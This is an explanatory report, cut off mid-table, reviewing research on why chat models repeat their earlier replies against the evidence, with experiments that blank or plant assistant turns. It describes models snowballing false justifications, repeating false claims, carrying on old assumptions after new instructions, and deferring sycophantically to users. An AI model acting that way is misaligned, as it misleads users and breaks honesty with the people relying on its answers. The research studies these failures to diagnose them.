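# Why language models repeat their earlier answers when the source text says otherwise

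## What a model reads before it answers, and where a wrong answer can come from

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation. It replies by continuing the text of the conversation so far. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, explains how that text is produced. A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user", "assistant" for the model, or "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service. A template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), with special markers where the speaker changes. The sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

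The model's only record of the conversation is the transcript. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers so that the programmer sends only the newest message, but the model still has to process the whole transcript, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input. Some models also write out reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI lets programmers send that back too, in encrypted form, so the model may be working from somewhat more than the user sees.

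After the model produces a reply, it therefore receives that reply as input at every later turn. Only the role label marks it as the model's own. Anthropic points out that programmers can write synthetic assistant turns, so earlier ones need not have come from Claude. Researchers often use this to put a sentence of their choice under the assistant label and see what the model does next. Here, "earlier reply" means any assistant message that precedes the answer under study, whoever or whatever wrote it.

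### Three sources of an answer

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, has a convenient notation, slightly simplified here. Let U stand for everything the user has supplied up to now, along with any system message, and A for the assistant's earlier replies. The next answer, y, is a draw from a probability distribution:

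y ~ p(y | U, A)

The model samples its answer from a probability distribution p, so the same transcript can produce different answers on different runs. This is why most findings on the subject are rates rather than single cases. The distribution depends on both the transcript and the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

Each of these places holds a source of answers. U normally holds the evidence, which is the text that settles the question, such as a source passage, retrieved documents or facts the user has typed in. The parameters hold memorised knowledge, which is what the model would answer from its training alone. A holds the inherited state, which is the claims, assumptions, plans and partial results that earlier replies have added to the context. When a model uses tools such as a database search, the results may appear on the assistant's side of the transcript,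 but they are still evidence.

Inherited state also includes more than wrong answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real conversation. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote the new code but kept a setting from the old code (the Jaccard metric, a way of measuring distance between data points), which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code. The model had kept the setting after the reason for it was gone, although nobody had stated a false fact.

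Earlier research mostly distinguished between a model's context and what the model has memorised. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), a survey, for example, counts user prompts, dialogue history and retrieved documents all as "context", so a source passage and an assistant's mistaken remark about it fall in the same category. This division is useful for asking whether a model will take in new information, but it hides the conflict at issue here, which is between two parts of the context.

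### The bridge example

In this invented example, each possible source of an answer gives a different year. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and that date will have appeared many times in a model's training data. An experimenter takes a passage about the bridge and changes the year to 1931. The conversation history also contains an earlier reply that gives the year as 1934. The user then asks when the bridge opened, according to the passage.

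| Answer | Source that prevailed |
|---|---|
| 1931 | the evidence |
| 1934 | the earlier reply (inherited state) |
| 1937 | memorised knowledge |
| any other year | none of them; a slip or a guess |

Changing the date in the passage makes it possible to tell whether a model read its answer or remembered it. If the passage kept the true date, an answer of 1937 could come from reading or memory. Earlier replies cause the same problem in ordinary conversations. A model that gives 1937 from memory, then receives the passage and gives 1937 again may be repeating itself or remembering the date a second time. When the passage, the earlier reply and the model's memory each contain a different year, the answer shows which one the model used. The words "according to the passage" make 1931 the correct answer, even though the bridge's true date is 1937.

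*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same kind and counted how often a model gave the original, the substitute or something else. A model trained on the Natural Questions dataset rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and one trained on NewsQA gave the original in up to 75% of cases. A large share of answers matched neither, so the conflict seems to have caused other errors as well as splitting answers between the original and the substitute.

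That study involved two sources, and an earlier reply adds a third. It also means checking two things before drawing conclusions from an answer. The first is whether the model has memorised the date at all, since a model that hasn't can appear to be reading the text faithfully. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts that state something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask about it. For some kinds of fact, the smaller models almost never gave the memorised answer. But several of them could not name the author of a single book in the set even without the false statement, so they had no memorised answer to give. The second thing to check is how often the model would answer 1934 with no earlier reply to copy, since some wrong years turn up by chance.

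Fouilhé and colleagues also give evidence that the balance between context and memory varies with the wording of the prompt, rather than being a fixed trait of a model. For Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. All 31 models became more likely to follow the context when the bare false statement was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. A result from one phrasing of the bridge question therefore might not hold for other phrasings.

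### Absent, not found, or overridden

Suppose the model answers 1934. It is tempting to conclude that the earlier reply beat the passage, but there may have been no contest.

The source passage may be missing from the model's context. It may never have been included, the software may have cut it to save space, or a search may have returned the wrong document. The model's earlier reply is then the only statement about the opening date in the context, and repeating it is hardly a failure to weigh evidence. The fix has to be made in whatever supplies the documents.

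A model can also fail to use a passage that is in its context. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) distinguishes access, which is recovering the needed text from the conversation history, from binding, which is pairing that text with the right question. In the bridge case, a failure of access would be missing the passage because it came many turns ago, and a failure of binding would be finding the passage but taking the date of another bridge it mentions. The study tested 13 models on questions about images and other media. Median accuracy on open questions was 93.7% when the question and material came together in one turn, and 72.3% when the model had to recover one or the other from earlier in the conversation. The split into access and binding is the paper's hypothesis about why accuracy fell. Some of the conditions also contained competing material, so the whole drop can't be attributed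 to failed searching.

In the remaining case, the passage is present and the model can use it, but the model still repeats its earlier answer. It answers 1931 when given only the passage and the question, and 1934 when its earlier reply is also included. Only this case counts as overridden evidence. You can't identify it from a single answer, because a model that never found the passage would also write 1934. To distinguish the two, you need a second run with something changed, such as the same question without the earlier reply.

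### Six names that are not synonyms

Much of the recent work starts from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which found that models do worse when a user spreads a task over several turns than when one message contains all of it. It listed over-reliance on earlier wrong attempts among the causes. Since then, researchers have used at least six names for something like that reliance. The names overlap in meaning, but each has its own measurement, so a figure for one can't be used for another.

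*Self-anchored drift* is the narrowest. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use it for cases where a model replies before the user has supplied all the facts, makes unsupported assumptions, and is then pulled by those assumptions once the facts are complete. They look at the probabilities the model assigns to the next token of its answer and ask how far these lie from the probabilities under the full prompt. Then they swap the earlier replies for empty acknowledgements of the same length, which is called neutral replacement, and measure again:

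Δ = D(split, full) − D(neutral, full)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Δ is positive, the content of the earlier replies shifted the model's probabilities away from the answer it would have given to the full prompt. This shift need not change the final answer.

*Context pollution* is a broader term, which Huang and colleagues apply to errors, hallucinations and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next. *Agentic Context Management* expresses it as the inequality p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U), averaged over tasks, where U is the user's side of the conversation and A is the assistant's. In other words, the model is correct less often with the assistant's side in its context than without it. This definition covers any such harm, whether or not the model repeated something it had said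 earlier.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures contextual inertia by having GPT-4o grade how closely a model's final answer follows the reasoning of the reply just before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally strong in conversations that ended right and those that ended wrong. GPT-4o also sorted the wrong endings by cause and attributed more than 70–90% of them to earlier replies. That figure rests on one model's reading of transcripts, and nobody removed the earlier replies to test whether the errors went away.

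*Contextual drag* can occur without a conversation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two failed solutions to a problem into the prompt, told the model to check them, and measured how much accuracy fell compared with attempts made without them. The failed solutions came from a small set of strong models, so the tested model had often not written them. On a number puzzle, the researchers also found that the new attempts were closer in structure to the failed draft than attempts made without it were.

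*Self-conditioning* is the tendency of a model to make more errors in a long task when its earlier output contains errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the history to vary the fraction of earlier totals that were wrong. Models were more likely to make an error at the next step when the history contained more errors. The new error need not repeat an old one.

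The remaining name, *conversational inertia*, refers to a pattern in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that when a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusual weight to tokens around the tenth position of its previous replies. This is consistent with imitation, but it doesn't measure how often the model answers wrongly, and the pattern appeared even when the replies varied.

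The related term *context drift* is better kept separate. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a gradual departure from the user's goal, and measures how far a model's probabilities are from those of a stronger reference model reading the same history. Both models read the earlier replies, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

### Long contexts and pressure from the user

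Two familiar weaknesses can produce the same wrong answer. One is that models get worse as their input gets longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) collects findings that accuracy depends on where the needed text lies in the input, and that it falls as irrelevant sentences or even blank space are added. Every earlier reply makes the input longer, so accuracy would decline somewhat over a conversation even if the replies were gibberish.

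Sinha and colleagues controlled the history, so they could separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at the hundredth turn was still below its starting level, so length alone lowered it. Adding errors to a history of the same form lowered accuracy further. Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by their own errors, while models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies in 264 split conversations with the single word "Acknowledged", and in another run with that word repeated to match the length of the original. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one. If length had been the cause of the lower scores, the long filler should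 have raised them much less than the short one.

The other weakness is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the facts. In the bridge example, it would be sycophancy if the user wrote "I think it opened in 1934" and the model went along. If the year appears only in an earlier reply and the user has expressed no view, the model has no user opinion to defer to. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tests both cases, with a wrong answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's previous turns. It groups the results under one name because both narrow the model towards what is already in the context. The two may share that cause, but they are worth separating for diagnosis, even though conversations often mix them. For example, a user who reads the reply and asks "so cars could cross from 1934?" has now added the same wrong year to the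 evidence in the transcript.

### When the earlier reply should win

A model often needs to follow its earlier replies. Users ask it to shorten its draft, fix the second of its references, or add a column to the table it just made, and it can't do any of these without seeing what it wrote. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user messages from real conversations and found that 36.4% of the later ones could stand alone. The rest depended on earlier messages, sometimes only the user's own but often a reply. When *Agentic Context Management* removed all assistant messages in a telecom support test of tool use, every model scored zero because this also removed the results of the tool calls.

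The strong resemblance that Chen and colleagues found in successful conversations is mostly this kind of continuity. Repeating an earlier answer is an error when the question should be answered from the evidence and the evidence contradicts that answer. If the user asks the model to turn its last answer about the bridge into a caption, repeating 1934 follows the request, though a good reply would also mention that the passage gives a different year.

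## What changes when the earlier replies are removed

Several of the removal experiments use the same test questions, which *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* made by splitting existing questions into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The pile grows by 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The paper splits this problem into five pieces. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each of the others adds a detail, such as the melting rate.

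A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays the user. It has all the pieces and sends at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it. The model under test replies freely, and its instructions don't mention that more facts are coming. If the fact about melting comes last, the model may already have answered "three hours", which was right given the facts it had so far.

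The researchers gave models the same information in three formats. The full prompt is the original question in a single message. A model that fails on it probably can't do the task at all, which would also explain its failures in conversation. The joined prompt is the question cut into reworded pieces, which are listed as bullets in one message. If models did badly on this, the cutting and rewording would be the cause, perhaps because a detail was lost. The split conversation presents the same pieces turn by turn. When a model succeeds with both single-message formats but fails with this one, something about the conversation caused the failure.

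The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Scores on the joined prompt averaged 95.1% of those on the full prompt. In split conversations, scores averaged 39% below those on the full prompt, and every model did worse on every kind of task. The split format was fairly lenient, since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

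Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (its 90th percentile score) with its bad ones (its 10th). Good runs scored only 16% lower than with the full prompt, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. One would expect this if an early guess differs from run to run and steers the rest of the conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

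### What the split conversation leaves open

In a split conversation, unlike a joined prompt, the facts are spread over many messages, the last message is a fragment rather than a request, the context is longer, and the model's own replies come between the user's messages. The 39% drop reflects the combined effect of these differences. Two other formats in the same study help to separate them. In one, the user ends the split conversation with a message that restates every piece. In the other, each new message repeats all the pieces so far. The scores below are averages over four of the six kinds of task.

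| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Joined prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the restated version, the last message contains everything in the joined prompt, so all the evidence is together at the end of the context. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than on the joined prompt, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The models are unlikely to have overlooked facts in the message they were answering. Unlike the joined prompt, the restated version also includes the earlier conversation, in which the user's messages agree with the restatement but the model's replies may not. Restating the facts recovered about half of the points lost by splitting the prompt, so scattered evidence probably accounts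 for a good part of the drop and the earlier conversation for much of the rest.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame elsewhere. In their view, a model that guesses at missing details and offers a provisional answer is doing what its training rewards. A real user who received an answer built on a wrong guess would object, but the simulated user just sends the next fact, and the model treats the lack of an objection as agreement. They divide the problem into two factors:

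P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

R is the response, C is the conversation so far, and I is what the user wants. The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly stated task, which they assume is stable. The second is its ability to work out what the task is, and they argue that conversations go wrong here. They add that larger models won't help, because the context often lacks the information needed to settle what the user wants.

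That last step doesn't fit this benchmark very well. By the final turn the user has supplied every piece, and models do nearly as well with those pieces in one message as with the original question. The point about silence is more persuasive. If the user doesn't correct a model's invented assumption for four turns, the model could reasonably treat it as part of the task. The earlier reply would then cause the error by changing what the user seems to want, rather than by competing with the facts. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real users correct such guesses. Removing the replies should help under either explanation, so the removal experiments can't distinguish between them.

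### Later models

The loss is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. Li and colleagues ran 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task on five models and scored the last reply from 0 to 1. The table gives the difference in score between the full prompt and the split conversation.

| Model | Loss in split conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
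| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

Grok 4.5 had the best score on the full prompt but not the smallest loss, so a model that does well on single messages won't necessarily do well in conversation. Scores for function calls and database queries fell in all five models, those for code and maths fell much more in some models than in others, and those for summaries changed least.

These figures are hard to compare with the 2025 ones. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but its scores in the earlier one work out to a loss of about .28 across the six tasks, against .193 here. Li and colleagues counted only the final reply and set the models to pick the most probable token each time, while the earlier study used ordinary random sampling. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna within one study is safer, and it shows a real but modest improvement. Liu and colleagues also found the drop in GPT-5.2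 and in the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

To isolate the effect of the earlier replies, Li and colleagues applied neutral replacement to finished split conversations. They kept the user's messages word for word, changed every assistant reply except the last to "Acknowledged", had the same model rewrite the last one, and scored the new answer. In the snowball problem, the model would now receive the five pieces in order, with no earlier reply saying "three hours".

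Blanking the earlier replies raised the mean score from .550 to .577 over 2,973 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of .013 to .041 for the gain. The average loss across the five models was about .19, so this recovered roughly a seventh of it. Based on that figure alone, earlier replies would be a minor cause of the loss.

The average is misleading because it combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by .223 on function calls and fell by .133 on code. The .036 gain on database queries could be chance, and scores on the other three tasks changed only slightly. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell by .149.

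The experiment doesn't explain these differences, but there are some plausible reasons. A function call is short, so a model can easily write it afresh from the user's messages, and an incomplete call from an earlier turn is more likely to mislead it than help. With code, an earlier reply may contain a draft that already meets most of the requirements, and a model that loses it has to start again. The filler reply, "Acknowledged", may also do some harm. Li and colleagues point out that the filler is very regular, and a model that has apparently answered "Acknowledged" five times might do so a sixth time, which would score nothing, though nobody has shown that this happened to DeepSeek.

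The gain of .027 is therefore the harm done by the earlier replies minus the help they gave. In four of the six kinds of task, answers are either right or wrong, so harm and help can be counted separately. Of the 595 conversations that had failed, 303 (50.9%) succeeded after the replacement. Of the 1,329 that had succeeded, 195 (14.7%) now failed.

The 303 cases are this study's closest examples of a model's earlier replies overriding the evidence. The facts were scattered through the context, and the model could use them once its own replies were removed. Some of these cases would probably have succeeded on a rerun with the replies left in, because these models' output varies between runs even at the most predictable setting. The other 292 failed with or without the replies, so the content of those replies can't fully explain the failures.

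A shorter context is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement, since short and long fillers raised scores almost equally in the 264 conversations mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues chose those conversations, up to ten for each combination of model and task, before they saw any results from the longer filler. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two fillers runs from −.039 to .035, so a length effect as large as the whole .027 gain in the bigger sample is still possible.

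### Replacing one reply at a time

Blanking all the earlier replies can't show which of them caused the problem, so Li and colleagues devised a method they call Turn Surgery. They blank a single reply, leave everything before it unchanged, and replay the user's later messages while the model writes a new reply to each. If the model made a bad assumption in its second reply and relied on it in the third and fourth, blanking the second gives the model a chance to write better third and fourth replies.

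They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly better with the full prompt. Blanking each earlier reply in turn gave 1,440 usable reruns. In 151 conversations (63.7%), blanking at least one reply improved the final score, and in 100 of those, more than one reply had this effect. Among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, 76 (48.4%) had a reply that, when blanked, changed the final answer from wrong to right.

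Averaged over conversations, blanking a single reply left the outcome unchanged at 57.6% of the positions tested, improved it at 31.5% and made it worse at 10.8%. Blanking early replies helped very slightly more often than blanking late ones, and a reply's distance from the final question made almost no difference. A rule such as "drop the oldest replies" or "drop the latest one" would therefore miss many of the harmful replies. Li and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B for traces of the influential replies, and the traces they found differed from task to task.

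The way the conversations were selected makes the results look better than they would in ordinary conversations. All 157 conversations scored as right or wrong had originally failed, so a rerun could only match or improve on the original score. The cases where blanking a reply lowered the score must therefore all come from captions and summaries, which have graded scores. The average gain of .148 per blanked reply applies to conversations already known to have gone wrong.

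Luck also matters here, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If a rerun with no meaningful change succeeded one time in ten, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations, close to the 48.4% reported. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, and there is some evidence that the effects are mostly real. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 cases (71.7%), the replacement had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or did nothing. The finding that harmful replies are scattered through a conversation therefore seems fairly secure, but the share of failures that a single change could repair is less certain.

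### Real conversations with less history

Split conversations are artificial, in that the user has one fixed question and never changes the subject. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from public collections of chat logs. Four models (Qwen3-4B, a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the users' later messages with five different amounts of history:

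- the whole conversation;
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply;
- only the most recent exchange;
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply;
- nothing except the current message.

GPT-5 compared each response with the one written from the whole conversation and chose the better one. One of the researchers checked 80 of its choices and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

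Summaries worked best. Summaries and the most recent exchange alone each produced quality at least roughly level with the full history for three of the four models. This standard is loose, since it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals. The placeholder, the closest match to neutral replacement, met it for only one model, and no history met it for none. Real users do rely on earlier replies, especially in follow-up requests. Removing the replies made little difference for requests that could stand alone.

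In this main comparison, the earlier replies came from the logs, so another model had usually written them. When each model wrote its own earlier replies instead, GPT-OSS-20B and the small DeepSeek model did better without them, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them. Huang and colleagues then trained a filter that decides at each turn whether to keep the replies.

These results show which response a judge prefers, but they don't directly show whether a model follows the evidence. To test that, Huang and colleagues used 103 of the split maths problems, where every answer is right or wrong. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies, and their examples show how the errors had spread. In one, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. When Qwen3-4B had only the height, it assumed the tree was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume.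 It used that volume in the following turns and concluded that the planks would earn $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it multiplied the lengths and got the correct answer, $96.

In another example, the earlier reply was correct given what the user had said so far. The question was how much tea there had been at the start of a party. After the user mentioned four students who drank 1.5 quarts each, GPT-5.2 answered four gallons. The user then added 16 students who drank two quarts each. GPT-5.2 counted only the new group and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. When its earlier replies were replaced with placeholders, it counted both groups. The earlier reply looked like a complete answer, which seems to have been enough to make GPT-5.2 treat the second group as a correction to the first.

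The placeholder condition also added a system message that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus on the user's latest message. That instruction may have caused some of the recovery. Li and colleagues, who gave no such explanation and tested other models, found little average change in maths, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

### How common the problem is, and the filler test

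Huang and colleagues also estimated how often earlier replies make later ones worse in real use. They had GPT-5.2 produce 729 responses across 150 of the logged conversations and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to flag any that an earlier reply had made worse. It flagged 104 (14.3%), in 59 of the conversations. In 39 of these responses, GPT-5.2 carried on with an earlier task or assumption despite a new instruction. Another 30 reused faulty or unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false claim.

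An example of the last kind, from Qwen3-4B, resembles the bridge problem. The model had written an essay on novels with child narrators and wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which have adult narrators. The user then pasted in a different text that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract of it. The model's abstract listed both books. Without the earlier essay in its context, the model wrote an abstract that included neither.

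The 14.3% rate depends on the accuracy of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to infer the cause of an error from reading the conversation. Its average stated confidence in the main kinds of flag was about 0.75 out of 1. The researchers checked some of the flagged cases by hand, but that can't show how many cases the judge missed. The rate also may not hold for chat in general, because it comes from 150 conversations that the researchers had filtered by length and topic.

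They then tested whether these errors came from the earlier replies or just from the length of the context. For the 96 responses in the three largest groups, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, either random Wikipedia passages or, for the coding cases, random code snippets. GPT-5.2 answered again, and the same judge did not find the same fault in any of the 96 new responses.

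The score of zero isn't decisive, because it was close to guaranteed. The judge's instructions define the fault as harm from something in an earlier reply, such as a repeated error or a reused formula. When a passage about an unrelated subject replaces the reply, there is no error left to repeat. GPT-5.2 could have answered all 96 cases wrongly and still passed, as long as its errors were new. The test would have needed to count correct answers to show that the filler improved the responses.

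The count was also more likely to drop because Huang and colleagues reran only responses that the judge had already flagged. If some of those flags were mistakes, or if GPT-5.2 made the error only on some runs, the count would have dropped even with the original history. Rerunning the flagged cases unchanged would show how much of the drop comes from this, and rerunning the 625 unflagged ones with filler would show whether the filler causes problems of its own. The filler did affect at least one response, in which GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies and described them as garbage.

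The test shows only that long stretches of irrelevant text don't make GPT-5.2 produce the specific carried-over content that the judge had flagged. The length-matched experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence that content matters more than length, because they scored the answers themselves and included conversations that had gone well.

### Replies that preserve a fact and replies that preserve a mistake

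Blanking a reply removes whatever was in it, good or bad. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also tests models with a history of good replies. Its benchmark has 209 long conversations in Chinese, and for three of its six kinds of task, 17 model configurations were run with three different histories. The history contained the user's messages with either the model's own earlier replies, replies written by GPT-5.5 (the strongest model on the benchmark), or no replies. Scores are the weighted percentage of requirements that the final answer met.

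| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Report the latest values after many changes | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until a condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The task with changing values is the closest to this report's subject, because the user's latest message on a point is the evidence and earlier replies may contradict it. In one conversation, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, while other figures also change, and the user then asks for the complete price list. Models scored almost 14 points higher without their own replies. Replacing those replies with GPT-5.5's did no better than removing them, so the models needed their own outdated summaries removed but didn't need a running summary.

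Fourteen of the 17 configurations improved in this way, and the other three barely changed. The gains varied widely. GPT-5.5 went from 85.5 to 90.1, Claude Opus 4.7 from 76.8 to 85.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 50.1 to 73.9. Both DeepSeek V4 models were among the three that barely changed, and DeepSeek V3.2 had been the exception in Li and colleagues' study. DeepSeek's models may depend less on their earlier replies being right, or more on having them in the conversation, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

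Earlier replies can instead help when the model has to remember a passing detail. For example, a user might mention that there is cat hair all over the couch, chat about other things for about forty turns, and then ask for flowers for the living room, suggesting lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A good earlier reply may have turned the remark about the couch into an explicit warning to choose plants that are safe for pets. Ye and colleagues attribute the 12-point advantage of GPT-5.5's replies over no replies to this kind of restatement.

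The models' own replies added only three points on average, and that average again combines gains for some models with losses for others. When its replies were removed, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 48.5 to 69.6 and GPT-5.4 from 62.1 to 71.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 35.0 to 16.6. These changes are much larger than the differences of a few points that mean little for a single model, given that each kind of task has only about 35 conversations and Ye and colleagues ran each condition once with a single judge. GPT-5.5's replies also differ from a model's own in both quality and authorship, and this design can't separate the effects of the two.

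The history hardly affected the remaining task. In one case, a user explains that staff may quarantine a batch of medicine only after a formal trigger, such as a signed order or a failed laboratory test. No trigger occurs, but the user later asks for a table of quarantine actions because a director wants one. Models tended to supply such tables whichever history they had, which suggests that the request, rather than an earlier reply, leads them to disregard the rule.

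## What happens when a wrong answer is planted in the history

Evidence that models build on their own mistakes predates the work on split conversations. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of twelve flights allowed a journey between two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained their answer. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%.

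Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes to support it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. The researchers then asked each model about the false claims from its own explanations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

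For most of the false claims, something in the first reply is a more likely cause than a gap in what the model had learned. The obvious candidate is the "No" that the model had already written. People usually blamed such gaps at the time, but a gap would affect both sessions. If GPT-4 couldn't tell that 13 doesn't divide 9677, it should have failed the separate question too. Missing knowledge may still explain the claims that the models failed to reject. The 67% and 87% are also probably a little too high, because every claim counted was false, and a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on such a test.

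Snowballing doesn't explain why the opening answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models answered before doing any working, and that testing whether a large number is prime takes more steps than a model can carry out while producing one token. When they asked the models to think step by step first, the errors on senators disappeared, and error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately, so a mistake in an early step could have the same effect as a wrong opening answer.

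The flight questions are the closest to the bridge example, because the list of flights was in the context both times. GPT-4 proposed a route that used a flight from city K to city G. Given the same list and asked only about that flight, it answered that no such flight existed, so it could read the evidence that its route had contradicted.

In this study, the mistake and its consequences are in the same reply, and the researchers didn't change the opening answer to test its effect. Later researchers have used planted errors, which are wrong answers that an experimenter writes into the history, like the 1934 in the bridge example. Running the same question with and without the planted error shows how much harm it does.

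### One wrong number after a complete problem

Lin and colleagues ran a simple version with 103 school maths problems and Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off. The user's first message contained the whole problem. The researchers then added an assistant message stating that the problem had been solved and the result checked, and giving a wrong number, usually the correct answer plus one. The user then asked for the final answer. Accuracy over ten runs per problem fell from 90.2% to 33.0%.

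The model could solve nine in ten of these problems, and all the facts were still in the context, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. The format might explain some of it, because the last message asks for an answer rather than a solution, and a small model that writes down a number without working through the problem will often be wrong. Putting the same request after a neutral assistant message would have measured this effect. A copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to rely less on earlier replies provides a partial check. It scored 89.3% on the same transcripts, so the format doesn't prevent correct answers.

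In another condition, the wrong number appeared in the user's message as a hint from an earlier "verified calculation", and accuracy was 63.1%. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the one for the assistant's version, so the gap doesn't establish that the model trusts its own replies more than the user's. The hint was in the same message as the problem, with an instruction to use the number only if it was consistent with the problem. The assistant's version presented the problem as already solved and was followed by a new request. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

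The same researchers also studied wrong answers that Qwen3-8B had produced itself, using 537 split maths conversations in which it had committed to a wrong number before it had all the facts. At the end of 324 of these conversations (60%), the model gave the earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the correct one. Masking the earlier commitments in those 324 shifted the model clearly towards the correct answer. In the other 213, masking made almost no difference, so a wrong answer can remain in the context without having much effect.

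### How many of the wrong answers are copies

Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether a model repeated the planted error or made a different one. The copying rate would show this. It is the share of answers that match the planted error, minus the share that match it without the planted error in the context. If a model answered 1934 to the bridge question 40% of the time with the earlier reply in the context and 2% of the time without it, the copying rate would be 38 percentage points.

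Nam and colleagues, who introduced the term pigeonholing, came closer to measuring copying. They used 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. In the planted history, the user asked the question and the assistant gave a wrong option that the researchers had picked at random. They repeated this exchange up to ten times before the user asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of each model's wrong answers that matched the planted option.

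| Model | 2 repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 94 | 98 |
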